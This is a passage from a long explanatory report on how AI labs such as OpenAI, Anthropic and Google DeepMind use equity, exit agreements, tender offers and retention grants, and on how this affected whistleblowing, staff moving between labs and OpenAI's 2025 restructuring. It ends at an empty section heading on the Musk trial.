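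In a July 2024 letter, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI to give up any provision that could penalise critics, including the power to stop them from selling in tender offers (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not, but it did not address access to tender offers. NDTV reported that it also repeated its promise not to enforce non-disparagement agreements other than mutual ones. The omission of tender offers is odd, since OpenAI had already promised its staff equal access in June and would have lost little by telling the senators so.

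### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to regulators

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It asked AI companies to accept four principles. The first was that companies would drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not retaliate against critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That phrase covers both banning the sale of units and cancelling them, while OpenAI's early promises had not covered both.

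Under the other principles, companies would set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with their board, regulators and an independent expert body, and would allow open criticism that protects trade secrets. If these channels did not exist or had failed, employees could make confidential information about risks public without punishment. This last request was the most contentious, because it would let employees decide when a company's internal process had failed. A company could reasonably fear that employees would sometimes be wrong, or would reveal something dangerous.

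Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that current employees feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, was the only current lab employee who signed by name. Nanda could therefore sell vested stock without asking the employer, but one person is too few to show that this influenced the decision to sign by name. OpenAI responded that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

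Other whistleblowers took the exit agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a letter of 1 July 2024, they asked it to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted workers from warning about the risks of its technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The SEC has a rule against agreements that discourage people from reporting possible securities violations to it. It can enforce this rule itself, so former employees would not have to risk their own money in a lawsuit.

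Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) followed up a month later by asking OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements, the number of times employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation. The SEC rarely confirms that it is investigating a company, so its silence is not evidence of what happened to the complaint.

The dispute also led people to ask about Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on the LessWrong forum in July 2024 that Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on a non-disparagement agreement, but had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said that these terms conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing them. People who had already signed could say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the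 terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. This was a narrower problem than OpenAI's because someone who refused to sign gave up severance pay rather than equity they had already earned.

### What the law protects in 2026

The laws and bills that followed would probably not have protected Kokotajlo. They mainly cover reports to the authorities or to people inside the company, and he wanted to be free to speak to the public.

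California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people at the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

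SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents these reports or retaliates against the people who make them. This is broader than a ban on dismissal, so a company would probably break the law if it cancelled an employee's vested units or shut the employee out of a tender offer because of a protected report. But the law does not mention equity or share sales, so a court would have to decide. It also does not clearly cover former employees, who are the most at risk of being excluded from sales.

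The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill in committee in June 2026, according to *S. 1792* on Legisletter, a website that summarises legislation. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would let people report AI security flaws and violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Anyone whose employer retaliated could get their job back and double the back pay they were owed.

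Senator Chuck Grassley's office presents the bill as an answer to restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, but its remedies suit a dismissed employee better than one who has resigned, such as Kokotajlo, who did not want his job back and had lost no wages. The bill's general ban on employment discrimination might cover cancelled equity, but it is uncertain whether a court would also compensate someone for a share sale they could not join. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals before passing them.

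Existing SEC rules have a similar limit. A company would probably break them by threatening to cancel someone's equity for reporting a securities violation to the regulator, but they usually wouldn't cover a threat to cancel it for telling a newspaper that a model was unsafe.

Employees also have to prove why they were punished. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier for the people it covers. Once they show that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the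 report.

Dismissal stops vesting, so a company that dismisses a critic can take away millions of dollars of unvested equity without needing a contract clause about criticism. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's later dismissals showed why the industry should not supervise itself. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a side in these disputes, but dismissal has the same financial effect on an employee whatever the reason for it.

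### What the labs' policies leave open

OpenAI still says publicly that it will not cancel vested equity and does not ask departing staff for a general promise of silence. It has published its internal policy on raising concerns, but it does not appear to have published its current exit agreement, the full terms of its equity plan or the rules for choosing who can join a tender offer. Outsiders must therefore rely on the company's descriptions or on documents that employees leak.

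The company also kept the control over share sales that had made the threat possible. It had promised former and current employees equal participation, but in December 2024 it gave current employees priority again. That change applied to all former staff, not just critics, but it shows how easily the company can alter a policy that no contract guarantees.

Some former employees have nevertheless criticised OpenAI while holding equity they could not sell. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left in July 2026 after eight months. The next morning he advised his former colleagues to sell if they could, because he considered the leading labs overvalued. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had about $700,000 in vested shares that he could not sell until after an IPO and its lock-up period. There is no sign that OpenAI threatened his equity. But Ho was criticising the company's price rather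 than its safety, so his case is only a partial test of whether the old pressure has gone. Widespread agreement with him would also have reduced the value of his own shares, and changing the exit papers cannot remove that financial cost.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided that conflict by leaving before he owned any equity. He resigned over safety concerns in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He gave up the equity under the ordinary vesting rules, which applied to anyone who left that early, whether or not they criticised the company.

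Anthropic went public two months later. Once the lock-up on their shares ends, its former employees can sell vested stock through a broker, so the company will no longer be able to punish a critic by leaving them out of a tender offer.

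## How do rival employers use equity to hire people away?

Employees who leave a private lab normally forfeit their unvested equity, so a rival has to offer them something they value more. The most direct method is to compensate them for the equity they would lose. Meta's offers to AI researchers in 2025 included such compensation as well as large cash bonuses, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

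The payment needed depends on what the employee thinks the equity is worth, which may differ from its official value, so employees who doubt their employer's prospects are the cheapest to hire away. The engineer in the earlier example would forfeit units worth $5 million at the latest price. If they think the company has a 40% chance of failing and that the price will otherwise stay the same, the units are worth $3 million to them, and a rival could hire them for slightly more than that in cash. If they are sure the price will double, the rival has to offer $10 million.

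Large listed companies can also pay in stock that employees can sell as soon as it vests. Google and Meta have offered researchers large packages that vest quickly, so that they could sometimes sell the stock within months, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. Staff at a young private company may wait years to sell their shares. But a company already worth trillions of dollars has less room to grow, so its stock appeals less to people who hope for a tenfold gain.

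A new company can offer recruits a much larger percentage of itself than an established one can, but the shares may become worthless. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $5.1 billion after a first round of $1.1 billion. At that valuation, a 1% stake would be worth $51 million on paper.

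Employers also recruit colleagues together. Lucas Beyer moved from OpenAI to Meta in 2025 with others from OpenAI's Zurich office, according to All Global News' *Meta AI Researcher Salaries*. People who move as a group keep the colleagues they work best with. Their departure can also reduce the value of everyone else's equity, which makes the next recruits cheaper to hire. In effect, a competitor can start the kind of worker run that Hoffmann and Vladimirov describe.

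### What did Meta offer in 2025?

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others for a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. That June, Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay, Fortune (2025) reported.

*Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman's claim about $100 million signing bonuses dishonest at a staff meeting. In a fuller account quoted by Siegler, Bosworth said that Meta had "a small number of leadership roles" that paid a premium. He said the $100 million was "all these different things" rather than a signing bonus, and that OpenAI was making counter-offers. Beyer also called the signing bonus "fake news". Altman could use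 the claim to present the people who stayed as loyal, while Bosworth was speaking to employees who might have wanted the same pay.

According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, WIRED reported, without giving a source, that Meta had offered $100 million as total pay for the first year of larger, multi-year deals. Other reports put the largest packages at up to $300 million over four years. The contracts are private, but these reports suggest that Meta made offers of about the size Altman described. They don't show that the offers were signing bonuses or that many people received them.

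A package of $300 million over four years is worth $75 million a year. Meta's highest-paid research engineers earned up to $440,000 in base salary, according to Fortune, and stock and bonuses could double or triple that. The largest packages were still worth more than 50 times as much per year.

Meta sometimes paid for a recruit's company as well. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. It also agreed to buy NFDG, a venture capital firm, before hiring its founders, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. Gross had been running Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI.

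Many researchers refused Meta's offers at first. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted (Quartz, *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*), but within two weeks Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers (Sternlicht, 2025, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort*). Meta also made offers of $200 million to $1 billion to staff at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. She said nobody there had accepted "so far" (BGR, *Thinking Machines Lab AI Engineers Refused Meta's $1 Billion Hiring Offers*).

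Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up, later changed his mind and joined Meta, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. The developer site daily.dev put his package at a reported $1.5 billion over six years, but this figure is much less certain than his move. Meta eventually hired five of the start-up's founding staff, so the early refusals were a poor guide to how people would respond to months of further offers.

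### How did the labs try to keep people?

A retention grant is new equity or cash that a company gives current staff on condition that they stay. Employees forfeit less by leaving as their existing equity vests, and a retention grant raises that amount again. If the engineer with $5 million unvested works another year, only $2.5 million remains unvested at the same share price. A new four-year grant of $4 million raises that to $6.5 million, so the rival has to increase its offer.

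OpenAI gave some of its staff one-off bonuses in August 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Its ordinary stock pay already averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people. Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025) reported that this was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before their IPOs, after adjusting for inflation. The average at those companies was therefore roughly $44,000. OpenAI's average does not show what a typical employee gets, because sought-after researchers probably receive far more than others.

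According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI also cut the wait before new hires' equity begins to vest from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, while Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made a similar change that summer. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without fear of dismissal before they received any equity, Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*.

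This change probably helps OpenAI recruit people more than it helps keep them. Someone with a $6 million grant who leaves after eleven months now keeps about $1.4 million, whereas they would get nothing under a one-year cliff. That makes it safer to accept a job at OpenAI, but it also means people lose less money if they leave soon afterwards.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Matching them would also have been expensive. Paying $100 million each to 1% of OpenAI's staff, for example, would have cost $4 billion, two-thirds of the company's stock compensation for 2025.

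Amodei said that people were staying anyway. Many may have believed in Anthropic's mission, but its equity was also becoming much more valuable, as the company's valuation rose about sixfold between early 2025 and February 2026. An employee who turned down Meta during that period may have given up less money than it seemed at the time.

### Who gets paid in a licence-and-hire deal?

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the start-up. Carta's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* describes this as a way to avoid the regulatory scrutiny of an acquisition. The structure can also determine whether ordinary employees get any money.

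In a normal acquisition, the buyer pays for employees' shares, and contracts often speed up vesting. In a licence deal, the start-up receives a fee and may pass it on to shareholders as a dividend. Employees with options become shareholders only once their options have vested and they have exercised them. Clauses that speed up vesting may not apply, because nobody has acquired the company.

Microsoft used this structure in March 2024, when it hired Inflection AI's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff. The Information reported that Microsoft paid about $650 million, which Inflection used to repay its investors with a modest profit. Most employees left the start-up but could get jobs and stock at Microsoft.

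Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI later that year. It paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). Press reports at the time said Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. Most of the staff stayed at Character.AI, and their payouts are less well documented.

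| | Inflection, 2024 | Character.AI, 2024 | Windsurf, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company paying for the licence | Microsoft | Google | Google |
| Reported payment | About $650 million | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Investors | Made a modest profit | Sold their stakes | Received a payout |
| Founders | Suleyman joined Microsoft | Rejoined Google | Joined Google and received a payout |
| Other staff | Most moved to Microsoft | Most stayed | About 200 of 250 stayed; recent hires got nothing at first |

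#### How Windsurf's employees were left out, then paid

Windsurf made an AI coding tool. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion, so Windsurf's roughly 250 employees expected a payout. The purchase collapsed in July. Google then licensed Windsurf's technology for $2.4 billion and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and a number of engineers, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

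Google's money went to Windsurf's founders and investors, but many employees got little or nothing. People who had joined in the past year received no payout, according to sources quoted in *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid*. Carta wrote in an update, *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*, that employees would apparently be paid for vested equity, so early claims that the whole remaining workforce had missed out were overstated. It was still unclear what would happen to unvested equity, or to employees who had not completed their first year, who Carta believed made up most of the staff.

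Windsurf had lost its leaders and core engineers, and about 200 people were left. Jeff Wang, who became interim chief executive, negotiated over the weekend with Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools. They signed a deal at 9:30 on Monday morning for Cognition to buy the rest of the company, according to *Cognition CEO announces the acquisition of Windsurf*.

Cognition promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds. It waived everyone's cliff and sped up vesting "for their work to date". Suppose an employee had worked there for ten months and had a four-year grant of 48,000 options. None had vested because of the cliff, so Google's deal paid this person nothing. On a literal reading of Cognition's terms, 10,000 options would now vest. Cognition did not disclose the price, so it is unclear how much money anyone received.

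Cognition had a commercial reason to be generous because it needed the people Google had left behind. Jeff Wang said that Cognition had invested too little in sales and marketing, while Windsurf had strong teams in both. Google could leave those employees out because it had no plans to employ them. The public criticism may also have encouraged Cognition to be generous. Staff at start-ups expect their leaders to look after them when the company is sold, and "if that social compact fails, the whole system fails", the venture investor Daniel Dart said in Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025).

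Three weeks later, Cognition dismissed 30 of the 200 employees and offered the others a buyout. The buyout included nine months' pay and the employee's full four-year equity grant, according to TBPN Digest's *Cognition integrates Windsurf acquisition with performance-first culture offer* (2025). The employee in the example would leave with all 48,000 options. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, expected people who stayed to work late nights and weekends. Windsurf's staff had obtained much better financial terms, but they could only accept how the company would operate or leave.

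### Did money cause the departures at Thinking Machines and Google DeepMind?

Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion and later discussed raising more at $50 billion, so its early employees had a chance of becoming extremely rich. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired two Thinking Machines co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and a founding researcher, Sam Schoenholz. Reports followed that two more researchers were leaving, one for OpenAI.

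There are conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure. Murati told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had dismissed him on Wednesday. Simo said OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct and had been arranging the hires for several weeks.

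Money was probably one reason for the departures. A former OpenAI researcher who was in contact with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that people were receiving "insane packages" to return. OpenAI was also closer to going public, and its employees had already sold some of their equity in tender offers. But people may also have left because Thinking Machines had less computing power, only one product and, for a time, an unclear direction. The researcher also suspected that Simo wanted to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising. This account comes from one unnamed person who did not work at Thinking Machines.

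Later departures had other causes too. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in July 2026 because of stress and repeated illness, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining to work on using AI to improve AI, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). By then, only two of the six co-founders remained and 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, according to Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). Those 13 departures can't all be attributed to higher offers from rivals.

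Google DeepMind lost even more prominent people that summer. In June, Shazeer left for OpenAI, less than two years after Google had paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought him back. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to found Discovery Loop.

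DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before their expected IPOs. The private companies' stock was an advantage even though Google's was much easier to sell. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and June 2026, which a company of Google's size would struggle to match in four months. Other researchers objected to the work itself. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

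### What does the data on movement between labs show?

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks the careers of more than 650 million people in its own database. SignalFire (2025), published that May, gave the share of each lab's hires from the previous two years who still worked there. In August 2026, Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. It excluded managers and non-technical staff, and may have missed some people.

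| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, May 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% | – |
| People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | 22, in 2025 | 5.7, in 2025 | About 2, in the third quarter of 2026 | 3, in 2025 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | – |
| Destination of people who left DeepMind, year to August 2026 (Zeki) | 25% | 14% | – | 21% |

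SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, as Fortune (2025) reported. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to 1. These figures predate Meta's summer campaign, so they don't measure how well Anthropic resisted it. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), did not repeat the comparison between labs, but it found that 9.2% of staff at six leading labs worked in recruitment and human resources, a larger share than at the big technology companies.

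Zeki's hiring ratios partly reflect growth. If a lab expands by 152% in a year and loses 10% of its original staff, it hires about 16 people for each one who leaves. With the same losses but growth of 97%, it hires about 11. Anthropic would therefore have a higher ratio than OpenAI even if employees were equally likely to leave either company. Growth alone does not explain a gap of 22 to 5.7, so Anthropic probably did keep its technical staff better.

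Neither data set records anyone's equity. A high retention rate could mean that people like their work, expect the share price to rise, or cannot afford to forfeit unvested stock. All three explanations are plausible for Anthropic.

### Who gains influence from the competition?

Competition has made a few researchers very hard to replace. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that they have favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to criticise company strategy in public. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep researchers like these. If the investor is right, such a researcher can have influence without threatening to leave, because managers already know that rivals would hire that person.

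OpenAI's political activity in 2026 may be an example. Brockman cancelled a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favoured the AI industry, after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, an independent auditing bill in California.

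These decisions may have had other causes. A spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI's policy positions depended mainly on how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies said executives were also responding to safety incidents and public hostility to AI. There is no public record of anyone threatening to resign over Brockman's donation, so the researchers' criticism is better documented as an influence than their ability to leave.

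There are few clear cases of a threat to leave changing a decision. The best is the letter of November 2023, in which OpenAI's staff threatened to join Microsoft, after which the board reinstated Altman. Nearly everyone signed it, so it shows the power of joint action rather than individual bargaining. By contrast, if Simo's account is right, Zoph lost his job two days after telling Murati he might leave.

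Researchers have more often gained authority by actually moving. Shazeer first left Google in frustration at its delay in releasing a chatbot, and after he returned he became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Google had changed its mind about chatbots by then, but mainly because of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI put Zoph in charge of the two colleagues who had moved with him. Dean and his co-founders could choose their own research at Discovery Loop, and Google still invested in the company and remained its cloud partner, according to *谷歌四位大神离职创业，老东家出钱又出算力* (快刀青衣, 2026).

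Losing employees to rivals did not necessarily make labs change course. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025, which Zeki's researchers think made it less attractive to scientists. It does not appear to have relaxed those rules in response to the departures that followed. Losing the people who objected most may even have made the rules easier to keep in place, as Hirschman's example of parents leaving a state school would suggest.

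Most employees cannot bargain individually for $100 million or for control of a project. They benefit when a lab improves terms for everyone, as OpenAI did by abolishing its waiting period. They can also act together, though a joint threat is weaker once the lab has secured the people it most needs through individual retention deals.

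## Did employees' financial stake push OpenAI towards an ordinary corporate structure?

Until October 2025, OpenAI limited how much its employees and investors could earn from their equity. It then removed the limits and gave all of them ordinary stock. Employees stood to gain, and they had shown in November 2023 that the board could not easily defy them. But the demands on record for the change came from investors, and some former employees fought the plan.

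### How the capped-profit structure worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $137 million in cash donations, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2019, it expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and offer staff "startup-like equity" (OpenAI, 2019).

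The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Each investor's and employee's return was capped, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected later investors to get lower multiples. Employees and investors signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts to either group.

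An employee's profit participation units (PPUs) therefore had a maximum value, and the board could decide that the mission required a smaller payout or none. Investors also had no claim on profits from AGI, according to Fortune (2024). If the same exclusion applied to employees, their units could have stopped gaining value when OpenAI achieved its main goal.

OpenAI did not publish the caps on staff equity. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, could not establish how the rules applied to employees. For example, if an employee received $1 million of units in early 2023, a cap of ten times their initial value would have limited the total payout to $10 million. Uncapped stock worth $1 million at that time, when OpenAI was valued at $29 billion, would have been worth about $17 million by October 2025 if OpenAI had issued no new shares.

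Some investors were also close to their caps. Asplund, in *OpenAI governance by force*, calculated that the earliest had made 86 times their money on paper at the $86 billion valuation of late 2023. Those who bought in 2021 had made only 4.3 times theirs, so the caps were a much less pressing problem for them. OpenAI had reportedly agreed by then to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would roughly double in four years.

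### Who gained when the caps went?

Removing the caps helped employees and investors only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. In a simplified example, their caps total $500 billion. Under the old rules, employees and investors receive all the profits up to that sum. Under the new rules, they own 74% of the company and the nonprofit owns 26%, the split OpenAI adopted in October 2025.

| Total profits eventually paid out | Staff and investors, old rules | Staff and investors, new rules | Nonprofit, old rules | Nonprofit, new rules |
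|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $300 billion | $222 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $676 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $2 trillion | $500 billion | $1.48 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

As Levine (2025) explained in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, the real claims were more complicated, because employees, venture capital firms and Microsoft were each entitled to different parts of future profits. But the example shows why people who expected OpenAI to earn trillions had the most reason to want the caps removed. Many employees probably expected that, since equity tends to attract people who are optimistic about their employer.

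The main criticism of the conversion relies on the same arithmetic. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues that the nonprofit had still held the majority of future profit interests and gave up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. This argument depends on a forecast of large profits. If OpenAI's profits turn out to be modest, the nonprofit will have done better with a guaranteed 26% than with whatever remained above the caps.

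### From a funding condition to ordinary stock

Press reports at the time said that investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and do charitable work, but would no longer be in charge.

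OpenAI said it was changing its structure because it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The announcement did not mention employees' pay as a reason.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general implied that she had helped bring about the reversal, according to *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, 2025).

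OpenAI kept its plan to remove the caps. In a letter to employees published with the decision (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He said the caps had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors.

SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on the conversion, though reports differ on how much. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) described a $22.5 billion payment that depended on the conversion. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, SoftBank could have cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion. By either account, OpenAI could have lost at least $10 billion if the conversion had failed.

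OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, converting PPUs into ordinary stock and removing the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and the other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

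OpenAI has not said how the 47% divides between employees and investors. Lightcap's estimate of what staff equity would cost in November 2023 was about a third of the company's valuation at the time. Employees have since sold shares and OpenAI has issued many new ones, so their percentage stake must have shrunk, but it may still be large.

### The case that employees drove the change

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes the fullest argument for employees' influence. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and describes how market pressure leads companies to abandon social commitments. According to the chapter, OpenAI protected its board from shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and Microsoft. It argues that these "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any shareholder does and can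 also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

This theory fits its main evidence, the dispute of November 2023, but is less well supported as an explanation of the conversion. The chapter is openly speculative about what happened inside OpenAI, and it also gives the need for capital as a reason for the for-profit structure.

If the theory is right, a lab that wants to keep its mission has to change how it pays employees as well as who sits on its board. The chapter suggests awards that deliver more shares if the company meets safety goals. But such goals are hard to measure, and a danger may appear decades after a researcher's shares have vested.

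There is better evidence that OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary partly because it needed to pay staff. OpenAI gave this as a reason in 2019. OPB's trial report *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) also says that the founders, including Musk, had decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract top talent and raise money.

Recruitment probably mattered in 2025 too. OpenAI says its new structure lets it raise capital and "attract and retain the talent" it needs. Altman pointed out in his letter that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations. A researcher with offers from several labs would have had a reason to prefer stock without a cap, even if none of OpenAI's existing employees had complained.

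However, staff did not need the conversion to get cash, because they had sold equity in a tender offer a few weeks earlier. The buyers already knew that OpenAI planned to remove the caps, so the price may have included part of the expected gain. The new structure made a stock-market listing easier, which would eventually free employees from relying on tender offers. But new recruits lost the tax advantage that PPUs had usually offered.

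### The former employees who objected

On 11 April 2025, 12 former employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider their arguments against the conversion. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their amicus brief, which lets outsiders to a case give the judge information. In it, they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). They argued that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025).

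OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and that its mission would stay the same. It added that it was adopting the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked.

This reply did not answer their main point, because the December plan would have kept the nonprofit but ended its control of the business. But it did raise a fair question about their interests, since those who had joined Anthropic, a competitor, may have owned equity in it.

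The judge refused to accept the brief. In the order, quoted in the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, the judge found that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help the court with the legal issues it had to decide. The judge therefore did not rule on whether the former employees were right.

Less than two weeks after the brief, a wider group published an open letter to the two attorneys general. Fortune reported that the signatories included Lessig, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and former OpenAI employees. The campaign, Not For Private Gain (2025), quoted the subsidiary's operating agreement in a follow-up letter. Under that agreement, the mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". Directors of a public benefit corporation would by default only have to balance the two. The campaign warned that this would weaken the mission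 even if the nonprofit could still choose the directors.

These objections show that having worked at OpenAI, and perhaps still owning part of it, did not make everyone support the conversion. But they are weak evidence about the views of current staff, because people who care strongly about the mission may be more likely to leave, and former employees can object without risking their jobs at OpenAI.

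It is unclear how many of the 12 still held equity. Page Hedley, who signed the follow-up letter, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2018, before the for-profit subsidiary existed, so he probably never received PPUs. Former employees who held PPUs could oppose the loss of nonprofit control and still make money when the caps were removed.

### What the Musk trial revealed about insiders

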